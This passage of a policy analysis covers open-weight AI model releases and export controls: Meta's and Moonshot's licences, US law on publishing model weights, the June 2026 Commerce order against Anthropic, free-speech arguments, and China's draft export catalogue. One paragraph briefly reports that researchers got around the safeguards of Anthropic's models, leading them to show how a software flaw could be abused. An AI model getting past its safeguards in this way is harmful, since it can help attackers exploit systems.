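| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open, under Meta's own licence |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion per token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the model had extra safety training because open weights carry particular risks. Lambert thinks it is Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added, which would explain why it scores only one point lower than 1.2 on an index that combines many tests. If so, Meta withheld the weights for ten weeks and released them once it had two newer models to sell.

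Llama has faded, though Meta has not formally ended it. Meta's developer site still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4 but lists nothing newer under that name. In August, Griffin and Wagner (2026) wrote in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that the family "appears to be heading toward retirement". Meta has also stopped offering Llama 3.1 70B through its download page and directs people to Llama 3.3 70B instead.

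### Why Meta keeps its best models closed

When Muse Spark Open came out, Wang said Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). He did not explain what he meant by capabilities. The obvious reading is commercial, since Meta has spent heavily on these models and wants to charge for access. Constantin adds that the EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, which favours opening weaker models. Glimmer's licence suits that exemption, but Muse Spark Open might not qualify because its licence has a revenue limit.

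Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made a broader case for openness in August. His essay *The Future is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg) argues that safety comes from a balance of power, and that people should distrust anyone who proposes to concentrate control of AI in order to protect them. A month later he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Constantin considers this nearly the opposite of Wang's policy. The two positions are compatible if Zuckerberg was objecting only to models that nobody outside the laboratory can use, but the essay's argument about concentrated power also applies to a model that only Meta can run.

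Neither Zuckerberg nor Wang presented withholding models as a way to hold back China. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg regards open American models as critical to challenging those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Wang expects Chinese developers to use the model and thinks this would be good for the United States. Zuckerberg favours restricting hardware, and in his essay he praises the export controls on chips for slowing foreign laboratories, but he opposes limits on distillation. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, quoted him defending the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe".

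Meta is behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gains if developers everywhere adopt its models and if it can learn from its competitors' outputs. Its decisions show how a private company's aims can differ from a government's. The US government might want to keep both Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open from China, while Meta wants to sell Muse Wonder and see Muse Spark Open used as widely as possible.

### The new commercial licences

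Muse Spark Open's licence keeps much of Llama's but replaces the threshold of 700 million users with one based on revenue. Lambert reports that a company deploying the model needs a separate agreement if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Products must display "Built with Muse". The terms also cover derivatives and outputs, so developers cannot be sure when they may train other models on the model's outputs. Companies may use the model for internal work. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the complicated parts and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, though no court has yet tested the licence.

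Moonshot uses a similar condition for Kimi K3. The first part of the licence resembles the MIT License, a short standard text that permits almost anything, but Moonshot adds a rule for companies that sell access to the model as a service. Such a company must sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have had total revenue above $20 million over twelve consecutive months. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* points out that crossing the threshold starts a negotiation rather than triggering a fixed fee. The threshold is a twelfth of Meta's, but it applies to a narrower group of companies.

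In August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3 on their cloud platforms, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). If the platforms charged Moonshot's own price of about $15 per million output tokens, its share would be up to $4.50 per million. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed how to calculate the revenue, what usage data Moonshot would receive or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals.

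Moonshot can enforce these terms much more easily than Meta can enforce its military ban. A cloud company has to advertise K3 to sell it, so Moonshot can see who offers it. Microsoft will not knowingly sell an unlicensed product when the owner could sue. Moonshot can also offer Microsoft a good relationship for the next release, which Microsoft does not get from a file already on its servers. Moonshot's partnership with Together AI, an American company that runs K3 on its own machines in the United States, also covers future open-weight models.

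These agreements restore some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to end them, an American host would have to stop selling K3 or risk a lawsuit, even though the model would still run on its servers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee describe the new terms as the start of a "monetization phase" in a strategy of dependence. For now, the terms look more like ordinary pricing. A host that finds 30 percent too expensive can switch to another open model, and Moonshot would then earn nothing from that host.

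## How the United States could block a release

If an American laboratory posted the weights of a model stronger than any existing open model on Hugging Face, a licence like Meta's would do little to keep them from a military institute in Beijing. Officials who wanted to keep the model out of China would therefore have to stop the upload. The obvious tool is export-control law, but Congress and the Commerce Department wrote most of it for machines, chips and confidential know-how, and they included an exemption for anything available to the public.

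### The exclusion for published information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out its export controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first checks whether an item is subject to the regulations. If it is, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, then considers the destination, recipient and intended use. An item that isn't on the list can usually go abroad without a licence, though not to a company on the Entity List.

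The current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from the export regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A laboratory therefore needs no licence to put its weights on Hugging Face, even though engineers at Huawei, which is on the Entity List, can download them.

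The wording leaves some doubt about whether the definition covers models with restrictive licences. Meta's Muse Glimmer easily fits because it has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Llama 4 fits less clearly, because Meta grants European companies no rights to it, which a government lawyer could call a restriction on dissemination. The first Llama did not fit, because Meta vetted each applicant. A laboratory that wants to rely on the exclusion therefore has a reason to choose a simple licence.

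Weights also have less protection before the release date. Laboratories often send them early to chipmakers and hosting companies so that the model runs well on launch day. The exclusion covers unpublished material submitted for publication to journal editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, but not material sent to engineers at a cloud company. Commerce could probably stop these private transfers more easily than the public release.

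Commerce has made two exceptions to the exclusion. It still controls some published encryption software, and in 2020 it added an exception for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun files resemble model weights in that people want them for what a machine can do with them and rarely read them.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it rationed advanced chips among countries, but it also created the first entry for AI model weights on the Commerce Control List, numbered 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and officials would normally refuse a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies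 from listed allied countries could receive the weights without a licence if they kept them in secure facilities outside China (unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025)).

The formula C = 6 × N × D shows how high that threshold was. For a model with 405 billion parameters, like the largest Llama 3.1:

D = 10^26 / (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13 tokens

That is 41 trillion tokens, about 2.6 times what Meta used. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion parameters per token, so it would need roughly 400 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach the threshold, although reinforcement learning would add to its total compute. A limit that looked sensible in January 2025 could therefore have failed to cover a strong model built in 2026, even a closed one.

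The hypothetical laboratory could have published its model in any case, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the entry to closed-weight models. In its conditions for approved data-centre operators, BIS also said it did not want to prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each strong open release would have narrowed the control.

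As a result, a company could publish its weights without permission, but it needed permission to sell them privately to a bank in Brazil. BIS accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

Donald Trump's administration never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff to ignore it in the meantime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)), though many accounts date the rescission to the May 2025 announcement. BIS formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips.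 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the deletions.

### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department took two leading models off the market in June 2026 without relying on that entry. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before major releases. Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter telling Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

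Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, raising fears that attackers could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the warnings to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models. The law firm Steptoe also describes a fairly modest result, in which the technique got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could abuse a flaw.

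Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. A US official confirmed the next day that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic made that model available to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, Lutnick told the company it no longer needed a licence for either model. Steptoe reports that Commerce's AI laboratory tested a new safety filter for Fable.

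OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without receiving such an order. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Commerce had fairly regularly used the same kind of notice, an "is informed" letter, for chips. Such a letter typically tells an exporter in private that it needs a licence to sell to a particular Chinese customer. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented and notes speculation that the government was singling the company out, since the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

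Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but he wanted that power to rely on outside assessments and guard against political favouritism.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR also allow BIS to require a licence for any item subject to them if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power does not seem to justify preventing civilians in Canada from using a chatbot.

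The accountant also probably does not receive an export, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export when the provider hands over no technology or source code. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

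American law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But BIS has said that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

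Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

### An order against an open release

Suppose Lutnick sends the hypothetical laboratory a similar letter on the Friday before its release. His case would be stronger in one way than it was against Anthropic, because the government would not have to stretch the meaning of "export" to cover a conversation with a chatbot. Anyone who downloads the weights receives the technology itself, and the Harvard Law Review considers access to weights probably a "release".

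The exclusion for published information is the larger obstacle. Commerce can send such letters only for items subject to the EAR, and weights are no longer subject to the EAR once they are published. Commerce could argue that the weights are still unpublished before the upload, so the laboratory needs a licence to upload them. The laboratory would reply that the regulation lists posting on the internet as a way to publish. If officials could forbid a posting because it had not happened yet, the exclusion would protect nothing, since every paper and program is unpublished until its author publishes it.

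The laboratory has the better argument, because an agency must follow its own regulations until it changes them. Harvard Law Review suggests that even Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion as a "plausible out". That defence fits an open release much better than it fits Fable, whose weights Anthropic did not release.

Commerce could respond by changing the regulation. It wrote the exceptions for encryption and gun files, and it could add one for the weights of models above some level of compute or ability. It could also act fast. Its November 2026 chip rule took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for public comments afterwards. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models of concern in a temporary holding category on the control list, once officials have worked out which technical features to look for. Commerce would still have to amend the exclusion for the listing to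 cover an open release.

Even a legally weak letter might delay a release by a few weeks or months. Wilful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that to test a reading of section 734.7. Anthropic complied within hours, although its lawyers had several good arguments. A laboratory would probably postpone the release and negotiate, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

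A letter blocking a release would achieve far less if it arrived after the model was published, because takedown requests would not reach the copies people had already downloaded. Meta found this after the first Llama leaked. Cautious officials therefore have a reason to act before a release, when they have less evidence.

### Sanctions law

The president might also be able to block a release under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. The act allows the Treasury to forbid transactions with particular countries, companies and people. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

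In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using this act to block trade in "informational materials". The statute's examples include publications, films, compact discs and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify as informational materials. Legion LegalTech raised the exemption in its lawsuit, and Harvard Law Review says Fable and its outputs are arguably covered. The Treasury applies the exemption to material that already exists, which fits a finished weights file better than answers a chatbot has yet to write. But a court might treat the file as a machine part rather than information. Winning this argument would protect the laboratory only from sanctions law, because the amendment doesn't restrict Commerce's separate powers under the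 Export Control Reform Act.

### What Washington has chosen so far

The executive branch has mostly declined to restrict releases of open models. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA advised against limiting the availability of weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and keep the ability to act if the risks grew. The NTIA defined the relevant risk as the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models and ordinary tools.

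The Biden administration's decision to leave open weights out of entry 4E091 was consistent with this advice. The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models, arguing in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that they have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It left the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer.

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given Commerce explicit authority to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security. Its supporters considered the existing statute too uncertain a basis for controlling models. McCaul's committee approved the bill that month by a large majority, but it never became law. Commerce later relied on the existing statute against Anthropic despite these doubts.

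Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed a bill in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, that would ban the export of AI technology to China, along with imports from China and joint research. A developer who posts weights on a public website makes them available in China, so the ban could cover most open releases without mentioning them. In the debate that followed, Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposed export controls on open models. Congress has not passed the bill.

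More recent bills deal with safety. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models before public release, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, no open release could comply, whatever Congress intended for open weights.

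The administration finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026. The review is supposed to be voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the details. Open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). One would expect the reverse from a review concerned only with safety, since a company can fix or withdraw a closed model after a mistake. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials may want more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones. If the exemption still applies, the hypothetical laboratory faces no routine federal review before Monday.

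### The encryption cases

If the government blocked the release, the laboratory's lawyers would also invoke the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They would probably start with the disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method, but officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and four years later a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. They treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that people must get official permission before they speak. American courts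 are especially suspicious of such rules, and this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no appeal to a judge.

The full appeals court withdrew that decision in order to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but later litigants cannot cite his victory as binding precedent.

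Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the trial court, but in April 2000 the federal appeals court for his region held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though computers can also run it. The judges added that the government may regulate what code does if its interest is strong enough, and sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed.

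The government no longer controls the export of most public encryption software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* lists free apps posted online as a common example of software outside the export regulations. Programmers who publish source code with non-standard cryptography must still tell officials by e-mail where to find it. A similar notice requirement for large models would give the government some warning but no power to block a release.

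### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish source code, which people write and read. The panel in Bernstein's case expressly left open whether its reasoning would cover object code. A weights file is closer to object code, because nobody wrote it by hand or can read it as an explanation.

Rozenshtein (2024) bases his case in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* on the argument that programmers use source code to communicate, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reaches a similar conclusion about laws aimed at dangerous capabilities. A limit on transmitting weights would target what they enable people to do, and courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code.

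Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models deserve protection as pure speech because they are made from human expression and model it. A restriction would then have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a law drawn narrowly to achieve it. The argument has some force for a model built to express a point of view, but a company could claim the same protection for a model trained on text for almost any purpose, including breaking into computers.

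Courts will more likely treat weights as mostly functional with some expressive value, for instance to researchers who publish a model for others to study. They usually apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at function. Under that test, the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it may not burden much more speech than necessary.

If an equally capable Chinese model were already on Hugging Face, a US laboratory could argue in court that blocking its own release burdened its speech and protected nobody. The government would have a much better case if the model could do something dangerous that no available model could do.

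### A licence with safeguards

Congress could pass a law requiring licenses to release model weights before courts decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections despite that uncertainty. This is sensible because, if judges later decide that weights are speech, a carefully drafted law with these protections could survive, while one that left licensing to officials' discretion would probably be struck down the first time it was challenged.

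The Supreme Court described suitable protections in 1965, in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. A censor must decide within a short, fixed period. To block a film for longer, the censor must go to court, prove that the law does not protect the film, and get a prompt ruling. The panel in Bernstein's case applied these requirements to encryption licences.

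Under a law on this pattern, Congress might define which models need a licence, using capability tests or a compute threshold that exempts universities and small companies. The hypothetical laboratory would submit its model 30 days before release and could publish it if officials did nothing in that time. If officials objected, they would have to bring their evidence to a judge, in a closed hearing if it was secret, and the judge would have a few weeks to decide.

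Under such deadlines, testers may miss a dangerous ability that users discover months later. But a company could plan around the deadlines, unlike the June letter. Commerce had published no standard for Mythos and Fable to meet, set no date for a decision and asked no court for approval. Judged as a restraint on speech, that order would have had much the same faults as the encryption rules.

### Where controls can reach

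Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A chokepoint is useful if officials can identify someone there who has to obey them. Before a release, officials can apply controls to the laboratory. For large models, they can also apply them to the companies that own the chips.

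The November 2026 rule shows how BIS can use chips in this way. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. At the speed Meta got from its chips, 760 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. Chinese companies can therefore still rent useful computing power below the limit, but not enough to train the largest models quickly.

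These controls can make it harder for a Chinese company to retrain or serve a large American model it has downloaded. They work only if the company needs more chips than it can get elsewhere, and they do little about a model that runs on a laptop. They also give Washington no say over whether a foreign laboratory publishes its own weights, although BIS can make training harder. Beijing would have to make that decision for Chinese models, and it has drafted its own export thresholds.

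## China's draft controls on exporting frontier models

In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, including models the companies had not yet released. Reuters reported the talks at the time and mentioned them again in an October story, published by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese leader Xi Jinping backed both openness and control in a speech in July.

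On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed revisions to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted export technologies in Announcement No. 48. The draft would make 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (商务部, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. The ministries also introduced a requirement to register exports, which took effect on 16 October.

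### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Exporters need a licence for technologies on the catalogue's restricted list and may not export those on its prohibited list at all. The ministries put 26 of the 40 additions on the restricted list and 14 on the prohibited list.

The prohibited AI items mostly concern particular data and uses. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex item by item, shows that one item covers large models that a company trains on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and then offers as a service. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that another covers AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government work. A general-purpose model that outperforms every rival is only restricted, unless it also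 falls under one of the prohibited items. The Global Times article quotes Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, as saying that "core" large models are prohibited and "important" ones restricted, which could be misread as a ban on exporting China's best models.

The items on hacking are harder to interpret. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find security flaws. A general-purpose model that programs well can do some of both, which is why the US government worried about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. If Chinese officials decided that such a model was malicious-code technology, its developer could not publish it under any licence.

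MOFCOM's spokesperson said the prohibited technology works autonomously and is a danger to critical infrastructure and defence systems (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). That description fits a purpose-built attack tool better than a chatbot. But AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies want to develop their own versions of Mythos, so officials may soon have to decide a borderline case.

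Other restricted items cover AI agents above certain thresholds (20 steps in a task, 60 agents working at once, 200 tools), the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. A developer that publishes its agent software with a model might therefore need to check two entries.

### Three tests for a large model

A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests in the annex, as Token Runner gives them:

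- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its ability is at a "globally leading level", which a note defines as the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute threshold is the same number as in the American rule on closed weights that Washington has since rescinded, and few Chinese models are likely to reach it soon. Take a mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion parameters per token. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, it would reach the threshold after

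D = 10^26 / (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 330 trillion tokens, nine times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Training the model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning could make up the difference only if it took more than eight times as much compute as the pretraining. A developer with only 36 trillion tokens could also reach the limit with a model that used about 460 billion parameters per token, but that model would be very expensive to run.

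A model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 will meet the size or ranking test first, if it meets any. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) called it the world's largest open model when it came out in July. It would be restricted if Moonshot had not already published it. Other laboratories could avoid the size test quite easily. In some months of 2026 the largest new Chinese open model had well under a trillion parameters, and a company planning a model with 2.1 trillion could reduce it to 1.9 trillion without losing much.

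Developers could avoid the size test by keeping a model below two trillion parameters, but they could avoid the ranking test only by making a worse model. The ranking test is the one that matters for developers who stay below that size, and DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) mentions top-ranked models in its headline. K3, which placed third on the Vals Index, would have met this test too.

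Models also drop in the rankings over time, as Llama 3.1 405B did. A Chinese model restricted only because of its rank would become free to export once enough models had overtaken it, perhaps within months. But a model with more than two trillion parameters would stay restricted, however outdated, until the ministries raised the limit. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

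### How an unreleased model can have a ranking

An open-weight model is presumably exported when its developer uploads the weights. If the developer has not released the model in any other form, at that point no outsider has tested it and it does not appear on any public ranking.

The developer could run public benchmarks itself and compare its scores with the published ones. This works for tests with known questions and fixed answers, but not for rankings that depend on users' votes or on questions the testers keep secret. Alternatively, it could first sell access through an API, which the ministry does not count as an export, and decide whether to release the weights after independent testers had ranked the model. Meta seems to have followed that order with Muse Spark 1.2, for its own reasons.

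For now, MOFCOM leaves exporters to decide for themselves whether the registration duty covers their technology. A company that expects its model to rank twelfth will probably register anyway, because registering is easier than arguing with the ministry about a benchmark.

The annex, as Token Runner quotes it, also leaves open which evaluations count as mainstream and whether the ten places go to models or to developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each sell several strong models. If every version takes a place, the two companies could fill most of the top ten, and fairly good Chinese models could be exported without a licence. Americans also run several of the best-known rankings, so whether a Chinese developer needs a licence could depend on an American company's choice of test questions.

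### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's main question is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's answers for the main ways in which Chinese companies serve foreign users. For a restricted model they come to this:

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
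| A new open release | Automatic licence |
| API, website, app or online software | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| A copy on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| A copy on someone else's servers abroad | Licence |

MOFCOM treats API access as a service because the weights stay in China. In June the US Commerce Department had taken the opposite position in its order to Anthropic. But MOFCOM's exemption refers only to restricted models, so it may not help a company that offers a prohibited one.

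If a developer runs its API on machines in Singapore, it has to send the weights there first, which is an export even though customers notice no difference. Alibaba, which has data centres abroad, could use the easier procedure for a company's own cloud. A developer without foreign data centres would have to put its weights on another company's servers and apply for an ordinary licence.

In practice, the exemption for devices would cover only much smaller versions of the restricted models. A model with two trillion parameters takes up four terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too large for a phone or a laptop.

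The ministry says automatic licences would let developers release open models "basically" as soon as they file. Models that developers have already published need no licence. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future open releases.

If the ministries adopt the draft, a Chinese laboratory will need a licence before it uploads the weights of a restricted model, and MOFCOM will have a clear legal basis for refusing one. The American Commerce Department lacks that basis because the US exclusion for published information probably protects the upload itself. The Chinese exclusion covers only technology that is already in the public domain.

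The proposed rules also treat a private sale more strictly than publication. To install a new restricted model on a German carmaker's servers, Zhipu would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could delay or refuse. If Zhipu instead published the weights for anyone to download, including the carmaker, it would get a licence automatically. The American rule of January 2025 also treated private transfers more strictly than publication. This approach makes sense if Beijing wants Chinese open models to spread while it monitors deals that give a Chinese company's private technology to a single foreign customer. It makes less sense if the aim is to keep a capability from foreigners.

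### The registration duty

Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any technology listed in the draft. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and includes exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must state the exporter, the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value.

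These questions suit a contract between two companies. Someone who uploads weights to Hugging Face cannot name the recipient and would have to list every country. Even so, DeepSeek and the Hong Kong-listed developer MiniMax completed the process within six days. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced this on 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

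MiniMax confirmed its part the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, as 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports. The registration covers the open release and foreign licensing of several models, some recently released and some still to come. Registering models that were already released is odd, since the draft doesn't cover published technology. MiniMax may not have published all their weights, or its lawyers may have considered commercial licences for foreign hosts a separate export.

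Registration is different from a licence, and the announcement does not say that MOFCOM can refuse a registration. It does give officials advance notice, however. MiniMax had to tell them about models that its foreign users had not yet seen.

Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, expects the duty also to affect cross-border investments, intellectual-property deals and takeovers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). In April, China's planning agency had already demanded the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents, as 财新网 reported. Under the draft controls, officials would learn of a foreign purchase of a Chinese laboratory before it went through.

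Some people in the industry welcomed the procedure. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quotes the founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses, who said smaller companies had held back abroad because they had to guess where the legal limits were. He expected others to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax in registering. An unnamed brokerage analyst said some foreign customers had been waiting to see whether Chinese models carried a legal risk. Neither had much reason to criticize a new government rule in public, but the founder's point is believable because companies can plan more easily around a registration form than around an unwritten rule.

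### Whether Beijing is building a switch

One can read the announcement as preparation for cutting off foreign access to the best models. In July officials were discussing restrictions on these models, and three months later they proposed a licence requirement for them. The requirement would cover every future open release of a restricted model. MOFCOM currently says its handling of applications will be "automatic", but it could stop a release by handling that one application differently.

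The API exemption makes this reading more worrying for foreign users. If MOFCOM refused a licence for the weights of Moonshot's next model, Moonshot could still sell access through its API. Foreign companies that had relied on downloaded files would then depend on a service that Beijing could cut off. Some would accept this, but many would not, because they chose open weights to keep their data at home.

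The ministry also promises extra help with some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, so how easily a country gets Chinese technology could depend on whether it joins. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the Global Times that a regularly updated catalogue stops other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies while they restrict China's research. His argument is about bargaining and would apply even if the models were safe.

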